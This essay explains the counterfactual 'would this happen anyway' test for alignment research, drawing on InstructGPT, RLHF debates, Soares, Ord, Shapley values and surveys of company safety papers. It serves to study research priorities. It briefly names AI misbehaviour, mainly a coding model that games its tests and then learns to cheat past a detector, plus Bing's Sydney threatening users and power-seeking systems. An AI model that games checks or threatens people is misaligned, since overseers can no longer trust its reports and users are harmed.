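# The "would this happen anyway" test for alignment research

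## What the test asks

The "would this happen anyway" test is a way to judge whether an AI alignment research project adds safety that we would not otherwise get. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including where they cannot check what it does. Someone applying the test asks whether, without the project, companies would have reached the same result while improving their products, or whether it would have emerged on its own as models grew larger. If either is true, the project at most produced the result sooner.

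InstructGPT is a good project to try the test on because the answer is not obvious. In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT language models the default on its API, which outside developers pay to use. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. The previous default, GPT-3, was trained to predict the next word of internet text, so it tended to treat a request as the start of a web page. Jan Leike, one of the project's two leaders, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

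The alignment team clearly made a better product. Whether it also made AI safer, and whether OpenAI or a rival would have achieved the same result without an alignment team, depends on exactly what the team did.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps.

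1. Contractors, about 40 of them, wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the team trained a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model turns any answer into a single number.
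3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human rating the results. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers would score higher.

The reward model stands in for human raters, who cannot rate every answer that training generates. Ouyang and colleagues say the language model ends up aligned to the preferences of a particular group of contractors and researchers. Those contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

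The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time over those of the same-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, the model invented information 21% of the time, down from 41%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful language, but measures of bias did not significantly improve. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of equal size because it was better at following the instruction.

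A researcher who had joined such a project to reduce the danger from future AI could feel some unease about these results. Better instruction-following attracts customers, and their money pays for larger models, possibly before anyone knows how to control them. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by one of the method's developers defending the work, a critic guessed that ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, was equivalent to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. The critic gave no calculation for that figure, and another commenter thought someone else would probably have used the method anyway.

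### Two questions and four combinations

That exchange mixes two separate questions. The first is the counterfactual question of whether someone else would have produced the result if nobody had done the project. The second is whether the result, whoever produces it, improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, meaning abilities that apply across many tasks, such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. A result that does so counts as differential safety progress. A result can be good for safety or leave everyone worse off, whether or not someone else would have produced it.

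InstructGPT gives mixed evidence on whether its advances would have happened anyway. Ouyang and colleagues note that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data when they deploy them, though the aim is to perform well on one company's use case. Other research groups had already trained models to follow instructions, using academic language tasks. When the InstructGPT team fine-tuned GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, the models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the team's own supervised baseline, while InstructGPT beat that baseline 73% of the time. So models that followed instructions were already on the way, but it is less clear how soon one as good as InstructGPT would have come.

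The two questions can come apart in either direction, and it is worth having an example of each combination in mind.

Some alignment work improves safety but would happen anyway. An example is training a travel agency's chatbot not to insult customers or give them unqualified legal advice about cancellations. This makes the bot safer but no more capable, and companies have their own reasons to pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Accidents damage the firms' reputations or bring penalties, so the firms spend on safety to protect their profits, and competition generally pushes them to spend more than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The provider may spend too little, because it does not capture the full benefit of its spending. A safety researcher who does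 this sort of work mostly makes it happen sooner. However, the paper's mathematical model simplifies the market and covers only lower-impact errors, deliberately excluding catastrophic risks.

Some research would happen anyway and helps safety no more than it helps capabilities. Work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large mass of data, is an example. Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), point out that pretraining makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. A researcher could therefore improve pretraining, see a robustness score rise, and report progress on safety. But every large developer wants better pretraining, and the same work makes the model more capable of both good and harm.

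Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as their example of work that is good for safety and would not happen anyway. It means getting a model to flag inputs unlike those it saw in training. They plot models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images for testing recognition, against how well the models detect anomalies. Among ordinary models the two rise together, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy, which supports the claim that this work favors safety. They also claim that the techniques are more mature than they would otherwise have been because researchers took up the problem early. That claim is their judgment, and no plot could show it directly.

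**Some research would not have happened anyway, but helps capabilities more than safety.** Suppose a safety team wants models to be truthful and finds a training method that no company was close to finding. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's analysis, truthfulness can improve through accuracy (the model is right more often), calibration (its confidence matches how often it is right) or honesty (it reports what it believes). If the new method works almost entirely through accuracy, the team has made a real difference to the course of AI, but by making a model more capable. The critic with the $10 billion guess in effect puts RLHF in this group.

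Work passes both parts of the test only if it is good for safety and would not have happened anyway. Much of the argument about particular projects is between people judging whether the work is good for safety and people judging whether it would happen anyway.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of preferring progress that favors safety is older than language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. According to *Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, he offered it as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole. Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding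 up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and called this differential technological development. For example, he wanted defenses against nanotechnology weapons to exist before many independent powers could build those weapons.

Both questions in the test already appear in Bostrom's 2002 work. He starts from what will happen regardless, then asks which technologies are worth advancing. He listed superintelligence among those especially worth promoting, which may surprise readers who know him for his later worries about AI. He argued that it could help against other risks and that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. The principle alone therefore doesn't settle whether a more capable AI counts as the danger or the protection.

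In a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence explosion: evidence and import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended Bostrom's idea from technologies to knowledge in general and called it differential intellectual progress. Applied to AI, it meant that work on AI safety problems should outpace work on AI capability, so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary ones. Alignment researchers now use the idea in a similar way.

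Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the test into something a machine learning researcher could measure. In their illustration, a researcher starts with model A and wants a higher score on some safety metric. Models B and C both have the higher score, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C has more. They call C's extra capability a capability externality, an unintended gain in general capabilities that comes with safety work. Because they think greater intelligence can help or harm safety, they regard B as the clearer improvement. They advise reporting any new method's effect on both the safety goal and something that tracks general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. They write that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved "by default".

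That phrase brings back a narrower version of the counterfactual. The default here is the trend that ordinary models follow as they become more capable, which a researcher can plot. The plot does not show what other people would have chosen to work on. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later examined the relation between safety benchmarks and general capabilities much more broadly.

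Some researchers have since made a routine of asking this question about their own papers. An appendix to *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) opens with "How does this improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?" The answer is that the framework speeds up general capabilities only in the way any comprehensive model of society might. The form in the appendix then lists the goals that count as general capabilities, including reasoning, planning, prediction, "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness". InstructGPT improved the last two most, so by that list it was capabilities research, whatever the team that did it was called.

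### Why alignment and capabilities are hard to tell apart

Part of the difficulty is that if alignment is loosely defined as doing what people intend, any gain in skill is a gain in alignment. For example, someone who commissions a translation program wants good translations, so a program that translates better does more of what they intend.

The InstructGPT results show that this reading is too loose. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The two models shared an architecture, but only the smaller one was trained on human feedback. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, yet it was not better at doing what people asked. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out with better prompts. The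 training used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, which left little room to teach the model anything new.

Whether InstructGPT gained capabilities depends on what capability means. If it means the best an expert could get out of the model, the gain was probably small. RLHF at first lowered the model's scores on several academic tests, an effect researchers call an alignment tax, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. If capability means what an ordinary customer gets, the gain was large. People who agree on every measurement in the paper can therefore disagree about whether it was capabilities work.

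The last part of the definition of alignment, about what people cannot check, matters here. A translation program that worked carefully only when the client could read both languages would be competent but misaligned, and more skill would not fix that. OpenAI's use of RLHF in 2022 relied on answers that contractors could compare, so its success there is little evidence of how it would do on work that nobody can judge.

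The test is also difficult to apply because many techniques improve safety and capabilities together. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that RLHF can amount to training a model to be smarter, because users prefer smarter models. An agent with a better internal model of the world is more capable and also less likely to cause harm by accident. An agent that plans further ahead can reach harder goals, and it may also take more care to avoid steps that it cannot undo. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest training on lasting human values instead of task preferences, which would reduce the overlap, but for most techniques the overlap is a matter of degree and someone has to measure it.

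Researchers who misapply the test and conclude that a result depends on them may spend years on what a company would have shipped anyway, and the main loss is the project they would otherwise have done. The opposite mistake is to drop useful work because it seems to be coming anyway, when nobody else will pick it up. This second mistake seems harder to notice, since a duplicated result becomes obvious when a company ships its own version, while a missing one may stay hidden until something fails. Dismissing a technique because it improves products carries a similar risk. Ouyang and colleagues argue that developers may not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax. If that is right, some of the safety methods companies end up using will be ones that also helped them sell products.

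## Stating what would have happened otherwise

People who think a project fails the test usually say that a company would have done it anyway. That claim is not much use unless it includes when the result would have come, who would have produced it, and what it would have looked like.

Suppose a small nonprofit builds a detector that flags when a coding model has passed its tests by cheating, for example by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. Companies that sell coding models want such a detector too, since their customers notice when code does not work, so somebody would probably have built one. How much the nonprofit has contributed depends on how much longer a company would have taken to release an equally good detector. It might have taken six more weeks, or it might have taken five more years, during which developers would have trusted test results that they should not have.

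Who would otherwise have built the detector matters partly because those people now do something else. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on mosquito nets. Without that spending, the British government's aid department would have put $500,000 into nets, and it now spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's impact is therefore $1 million, minus the $500,000 of nets that would have been bought anyway, plus $250,000 for the value of the department's other spending, which comes to $750,000. The same correction applies to the detector, but there it can reduce the impact. If the nonprofit's detector frees the company's engineers to make the coding model more powerful, the nonprofit has in effect contributed to capabilities work.

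The company's detector might also have differed from the nonprofit's. The company might have kept its version private, or trained its model against it until the model learned to cheat in ways the detector missed. The nonprofit might publish its version along with a collection of cheating attempts that rival companies and government testers can use. But the company has more data from real customers, so its detector could also have been better.

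### The lead and what it is worth

The lead is the time by which a project brings a result forward compared with what would have happened without it. With an estimate of the lead, the project's effect on safety is a sum:

*value of having the result earlier + value of its different form − cost of dangerous capabilities arriving earlier*

The downside comes from capability externalities, because a good detector helps a company train a stronger coding model, and stronger coding models speed up AI research in general. If the benefits outweigh this downside, the project does some good, but the researchers may not have chosen well, because another project might have done more.

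Suppose the nonprofit could finish its detector today, and a well-informed person gives the following odds for what would happen without it. The numbers are invented.

| Without the project | Probability | Lead | Useful lead, if nobody can build on the result for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds it in 1.5 years | 0.7 | 1.5 years | 0 |
| A company builds it in 4 years | 0.2 | 4 years | 2 years |
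| Nobody builds it within 6 years | 0.1 | 6 years | 4 years |
| Expected value | | 2.45 years | 0.8 years |

The expected lead is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.45 years, even though a company would probably have built the detector within 18 months.

The last column covers the case where the result arrives before anyone can use it for further safety work, perhaps because the follow-up research needs larger models than exist today. Each lead then shrinks by two years, though never below zero, and the expected useful lead is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8 years. The most likely case now adds nothing, so all the value comes from the 30% of cases in which companies are slow or never do the work, and those are the cases people know least about. Moving ten percentage points from "1.5 years" to "nobody" raises the expected lead by about 18%, from 2.45 to 2.9 years, but raises the useful lead by 50%,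 from 0.8 to 1.2 years. Counting up to ten years instead of six also gives a useful lead of 1.2 years, and the cutoff is a matter of choice.

The two idle years reduce the benefit without necessarily reducing the harm, since a company can use the detector to improve its product from the first day. Suppose a useful year of lead is worth 10 points, the nonprofit's better version adds 2, and each month by which dangerous capabilities arrive earlier subtracts 5. A useful lead of 0.8 years and the better version are then worth 10 points together, so the project breaks even if it brings dangerous capabilities forward by two months. If follow-up research could have started immediately, the break-even point would have been more than five months.

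### The "neutral or harmful" dilemma

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He argued that RLHF did little to speed up AI, partly because it was increasingly certain that somebody would have done it. In a blunt version of the test, a commenter replied that if this was true, Christiano's work must have been neutral, because people would have done RLHF without caring about alignment, and that if it was false, the work was harmful because of its capability externalities.

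Christiano answered the charge of neutrality by saying that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He compared the commenter's argument to saying that people who scale up language models have no effect on when powerful AI arrives, since others would scale them up for other reasons. In his view, the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

He is right that the charge holds only if the work came almost no earlier than it would have otherwise and the other version would have taken much the same form. He claimed that doing RLHF early let people start sooner on the methods that were supposed to follow, and that it pushed them toward a clean technique with a reward researchers can adjust, instead of a hackier fix.

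However, the lead turned out to be less useful than Christiano had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, to give interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but by his own account he was off by a factor of about 100. He said the most compelling argument against his impact was that researchers could have waited for others to do RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suit smaller models. His work had the same problem as the detector that nobody can build on for two years.

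If nobody else would have done the work, Christiano's team is responsible for all of its effects, but the good ones still have to be weighed against the bad before the work can be called harmful, as Christiano himself pointed out. The commenter expected this comparison to go badly because progress on capabilities is far easier than progress on alignment. Christiano thought this irrelevant, because what matters is the share of capabilities progress that comes from alignment researchers. If such progress is easy, it is also easy for the much larger number of people who work on it full time. That seems right on average, but it could fail where alignment researchers happen to work on something the others have overlooked. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and his critics is about whether RLHF was such a case.

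The dilemma does apply to anyone who assumes a long lead when counting benefits and a short one when counting harm. The critic who guessed at $10 billion recalled RLHF researchers saying in earlier conversations that the work would probably not happen otherwise. Someone who says that cannot also excuse the commercial effects by arguing that another team would have caused them. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do RLHF eventually.

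### Work that has to happen in order

Subtracting harms from benefits assumes that enough benefit can make up for the harm. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that this is often false. He was answering researchers who say their work is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities.

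In his toy model, aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work that people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, and extra people cannot shorten them. The four can run at the same time, so the job takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves 24, which is too few to finish the job even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of parallel research.

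Soares's example of parallel work is studying the mind of the first advanced AI, where many people could make observations at once. He thinks theoretical work is more often serial, because a researcher may need years alone to rebuild a set of concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity, and a field may need to raise a new generation on half-right ideas before someone finds better ones. In his post, a fictional capabilities researcher predicts that money and talented people will arrive once dangerous AI is close. Soares is skeptical, but he argues that even if this is right, a field that has to rebuild its ideas three times is unlikely to do so in five years, however many people join.

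In his defense of RLHF, Christiano takes nearly the opposite view of when the important work happens. He expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers have systems close to posing a risk, because then they can study problems such as deception in real examples. He also thinks slowing AI now would partly lead to faster progress later, as companies catch up. On this view, losing a month early matters much less than losing one at the end. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the remaining work is theoretical, and a toy model cannot settle that. Soares chose the 25 years as an illustration and wrote that his own median estimate for AGI was less than decades away.

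Extra people can also help with serial work by trying different approaches, one of which may turn out to be a shortcut. Suppose each attempt at one of the 25-year pieces has a 10% chance of finishing in 20. With one attempt at each of the four pieces, the chance that all four finish early is 0.01%. With 20 independent attempts at each, it is about 60%. Real attempts would be less independent, since researchers read the same papers. Even the shortcut takes 20 years.

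One commenter on Soares's post thought that even a favorable trade of capabilities progress for alignment progress might achieve little, since other companies and countries could keep training models without using the alignment solution. Another answered that people would have a reason to use aligned AI if it cost no more to build and had some benefit. Finding an alignment method two years early is therefore valuable only if someone adopts it.

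Another commenter observed that most of the ways research might help alignment have not happened yet, so people can reason their way to any conclusion and will tend to find that their own project is good on balance. This supports Soares's suspicion of capabilities researchers, but it also applies to him. He makes an exception for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed minds are, which is close to his own institute's work. He argues that it is more serial than most alignment work, that its results would help more if they did advance capabilities, and that its researchers are unlikely to publish record-breaking models. When a commenter asked which parts of the AI company Anthropic's research used up serial time, the reply was that Anthropic was on his list because the belief that alignment has to wait for AGI seemed common there. That impression of the company's culture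 is little evidence about any particular project.

Soares also notes that unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to bring AGI forward, but could bring it forward by more time. If a mainstream project did not produce an idea, another team probably would within months or a few years, so the project's lead is short. A mainstream project with a 60% chance of bringing AGI forward by two months has the same expected effect (about 0.1 years) as an unusual one with a 2% chance of bringing it forward by five years. He advises both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

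### Whether to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord gives reasons for caution about starting work as soon as possible, even when some of it has to happen in order. Existential risk is the risk of losing humanity's long-term future, by extinction or otherwise.

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness: the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn that another risk was larger, that policy work mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

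Other kinds of work are worth more early on. Changing a movement's direction works best before it has built up resources in the wrong place. Improving skills and organizations sooner brings benefits for longer, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought such work could be worth ten times as much if done early. Both factors are guesses, with no calculation behind them.

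He also lists serial depth, which is Soares's concern, and says it is the factor he is least sure about. His business examples, which involve projects whose steps are known, suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead, far less than 25. If alignment needs new concepts, as Soares thinks, the history of physics and mathematics may be a better guide, but it may instead need mostly engineering.

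In the comments on Ord's essay, one reader argued that people learn things from concrete research that they would never learn by theorizing, and that a movement needs some research to gather around. Ord had allowed that early research can guide later work, give the subject academic credibility or help with recruiting. Another reader considered a case where AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research would start only after 20. If AI arrives in 10 years, an early researcher does a large share of all the safety work that ever gets done. Someone objected that this gain cancels out, because the early researcher solves the easy problems and leaves harder ones to the others. But if AI arrives before the others start, nobody else would have solved the easy problems, so the gain doesn't cancel out.

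Ord's advice depends on his timeline. In the survey he relied on, the experts' median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which was 25 to 35 years away when he wrote. Someone who now expects powerful AI within a few years has less reason to wait for a clearer understanding of the problem and less time for recruiting to produce results.

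### Credit when several people are necessary

Counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total value when a result needs more than one person. Suppose two people found an alignment organization whose work is worth 100 points. One can do the research, the other can raise the money, and neither could have started it alone, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100. Together that makes 200, twice what the organization's work is worth. Anyone who adds up such figures across the field will overestimate what it has achieved.

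It can also lead people to choose badly. In an example Sempere uses, two donors have $1,000 each. One project needs all $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Two others each cost $1,000 and produce 10 units. If each donor thinks only of their own counterfactual impact, and expects the other to join, both pick the joint project, because 15 is more than 10. Together they produce 15 units, when funding the two smaller projects would have produced 20.

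Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so each gets a counterfactual impact of zero because the other would have invented it anyway. Harm can go uncounted in the same way. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it, doing 10 million units of damage between them. Each can say that the other nine would have done the damage anyway. Safety teams that publish a capabilities advance because it is "coming anyway" may be in this position, if it is coming because several teams reason the same way.

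Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among participants. It considers every order in which they could join one at a time, and gives each person the average amount by which the total rises when that person joins. The shares always add up to the total. Whichever co-founder joins second adds all 100 points, so each gets 50. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, and each person who released GPT-2 gets 1 million units of blame.

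The Shapley value also divides credit for a job that several people could do. Suppose an organization has one job worth 100 points and three qualified applicants with nothing else to do. Each applicant has a counterfactual impact of zero, since another would take the job. The Shapley value gives each applicant about 8 points and the organization 75.

Sempere recommends that people try to maximize their Shapley value, but this can mislead them too. Suppose three teams could each attempt a problem worth 100 points, and each attempt would use resources worth 20 points and have an independent 50% chance of success. The expected net gain is 30 points if one team tries, 35 if two try and 27.5 if all three do, so two should try. But each team's Shapley share when all three try is about 29 points, so if the teams ask only whether their share exceeds the 20 points they each use, all three will go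 ahead.

A team that knows the other two are going ahead gets the right answer from the counterfactual. It would add 12.5 points at a cost of 20, so it should do something else. But if every team only assumes that the other two will try, all three drop out and nobody solves the problem. The teams could avoid both mistakes by talking to each other, but an alignment researcher often can't ask a company about its plans and has to forecast them.

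## Forecasting what companies will do unprompted

Companies publish some of their plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, lists goals in security, protection against misuse, alignment and policy. But it covers only some of the company's priorities, and a heading as broad as alignment doesn't show whether Anthropic is about to build a particular detector. To predict that, a researcher has to ask what reason the company would have to build it.

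### Which failures companies fix

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) consider three reasons for a company to do safety research: protecting its reputation, complying with regulation, and making its products more useful. This suggests that a company will probably act on a particular failure unprompted if doing so would serve at least one of these purposes.

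- Customers see the failure. Anyone who typed a request into GPT-3 and got back something like the start of a web page knew that it hadn't worked.
- The failure is frequent. GPT-3 invented information so often that most regular users would have run into it.
- It embarrasses the company. Soon after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, the chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users, which damaged Microsoft's reputation.
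- It blocks a sale. Hospitals need strong guarantees that a diagnostic system will not simply report what the doctor hopes to hear, so a company that wants to sell to them has to work on honesty.
- A law requires a fix. EU data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their data. That is a reason to study unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model without training it again from scratch. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice.

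Some serious failures have none of these features, and rare ones are hard to measure. Anthropic acknowledged this when describing an experiment in which its Claude model devised ways to correct alignment failures, noting that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to cover.

Other problems stay hidden from customers. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company left contractors' chats unscreened for eleven months. Customers could not have noticed this, and it gave them no reason to complain.

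A failure can also be too distant to worry a company this year. Delaney and colleagues give the example of AI systems that gather money and other resources to pursue their goals without interference, which is mostly a danger from systems more advanced than today's. Preventing this could also make systems perform worse. A system that manages a supply chain has to make complicated plans and pursue its goals persistently, and these are the same tendencies that make researchers worry about power-seeking.

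Finally, the harm may fall on people other than the developer. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading algorithms helped to briefly wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market. When it is unclear whose system caused the damage, no single developer has much reason to study the problem. The provider in Tsoy's model may underspend on safety for a similar reason.

These features predict that a company will do something about a failure, but the company may not remove the cause. Suppose customers complain that a coding model edits its tests. The company trains the model until the complaints stop, and the model now cheats in ways that customers don't notice. The company now has much less reason to work on this hidden cheating. A nonprofit that wants to know whether its detector is needed should therefore forecast which problems will remain after the company's easiest fix.

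### What three companies published

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also looked at what companies had done, collecting safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and ran a keyword search of a preprint server. An early version missed some papers because of a coding error, and the corrected version has 80. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best. The last column of the table condenses their judgments about incentives, which they discuss in prose without giving scores.

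| Approach | Papers | Incentive for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: better training on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | Strong for RLHF and similar methods, which make chatbots more helpful and less offensive; weaker for methods that need years of research |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what the numbers inside a model represent | 19 | Mixed: it attracts technical staff and may lead to better models, but customers rarely notice and it could hasten burdensome rules |
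| Robustness: acceptable behavior on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Strong: it prevents embarrassing incidents and allows high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Strong, since regulators increasingly ask for them, but companies may prefer tests that are easy to pass |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak until models show the problem, and a fix may make them less useful |
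| Honest AI | 3 | Strong, since reliable systems are worth more, though some methods are still very theoretical |
| Safety by design: AI built on inherently safer principles than today's | 2 | Weak: speculative and slow to pay off |
| Unlearning | 2 | Moderate: it helps with privacy law and reputation but rarely makes a model more useful |
| Model organisms of misalignment: models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them | 1 | Weak or negative: it risks bad publicity, new regulation and legal liability |
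| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Mixed: agents have to work together, but it is unclear who takes the blame when they fail |
| Control: keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 | Weak, though it might let companies deploy models they would otherwise hold back |

Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would progress slowly without outside money or effort. They expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, though for control this depended on outside researchers first showing that it was promising.

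A count for a whole category can mislead. The first row includes both RLHF, which every company uses, and debate, which was mostly not ready to use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that would become useful sooner. A researcher who concludes from the 31 papers that companies already do enough work on human feedback could drop a debate project that no company was going to do.

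The data also have gaps. When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that it missed about half of the company's interpretability work. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts that he considered comparable to some Anthropic posts in the data, and two more papers that a broad definition would include. Oscar Delaney, one of the study's authors, replied that the search had missed the papers because their titles lacked the right keywords and DeepMind's website did not link to them. He had counted the Anthropic posts because Anthropic called them papers on its site. He left the data unchanged because adding papers for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent.

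Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 24% of the papers to about 30%, which barely changes the forecast for that category but does affect the explanation. Delaney and colleagues suggested that interpretability might reflect Anthropic's particular values and history, because Anthropic had written 12 of the 17 papers (they give the total as 19 elsewhere). If DeepMind did twice as much as they counted, interpretability looks less like one company's special interest. The count of zero for multi-agent safety is also too low, since Delaney and colleagues mention relevant DeepMind work that their search missed.

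Unpublished research is a bigger gap. Delaney and colleagues think the gap particularly affects robustness, since a paper on how to resist attacks could help attackers.

The incentive analysis also leaves out the values of company staff, although all three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI. Someone deciding what to work on this year may not care whether Anthropic does interpretability out of conviction or for profit, as long as it keeps doing it. The reason matters more over several years, because a company short of money is more likely to cut research it does only because its staff believe in it.

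### Business reasons for alignment work

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied a larger set of papers and make a stronger claim about motives. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight types. They then searched titles and abstracts for keywords on risks that appear once people are using a system, and divided the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked. (The total may count the safety papers twice, because it is the sum of 8,261 papers listed as all generative AI research and the 1,178.)

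Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with areas of use the researchers consider high-risk, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. They conclude that business incentives increasingly shape research priorities. Companies have the best data on how their products cause harm, but publishing it could hurt sales or bring lawsuits.

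This reading is plausible, but the headline figure is weak evidence for it. University researchers, who have no product to protect, covered the same areas in only 6% of their papers. Strauss and colleagues themselves offer two other explanations, that outside researchers cannot get the data and that concern about existential risk has drawn attention away from current harms and toward unlikely catastrophes.

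The breakdown by topic supports their claim better. Companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities, but nearly as many on accuracy (24 against 28), which includes invented facts and coding errors. They published 8 on misinformation, against the universities' 53. Customers notice when a model gets facts wrong, while other people bear most of the harm from misinformation. The numbers are small and come from keyword searches, but they fit the idea that companies study the failures their customers notice.

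Strauss and colleagues also describe a case where embarrassment was not enough to make companies more cautious. Character.ai faces lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit content in romantic role-play with its own bots. The harm was public, but preventing it would have meant restricting something users wanted.

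In 2023 the computer scientist Jessica Dai had already argued, in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, that alignment work at companies often turns into "product development in disguise". She compared RLHF to a focus group, since people say which answers they prefer and the company adjusts the product. The same goes for methods in which an AI rates the answers using written principles. She doubted it was a coincidence that the main research directions were also well suited to building better products. She also thought they mostly made chatbots sound good without making them good. For example, when she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, studious girl called Mei.

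Dai's argument is stronger as a forecast than as a criticism of the methods. If RLHF makes products better, companies will keep improving it, whatever anyone thinks about existential risk. But RLHF could still help with long-term safety, and Dai acknowledges that such methods may help with concrete harms.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, reached a similar forecast from a more sympathetic starting point in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022). He had come to think that people would obviously do simple versions of several well-known alignment ideas by default. These included adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail, and amplification, in which people use existing AI systems to help them judge a new one. Anyone who asks an AI system questions all day will think of asking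 it to check the next system's answers. Debate also seemed to him easy to think of. He concluded that the researchers who had proposed these ideas were mostly working out the limits of methods that people would use anyway. He was less sure that people would push the methods to those limits.

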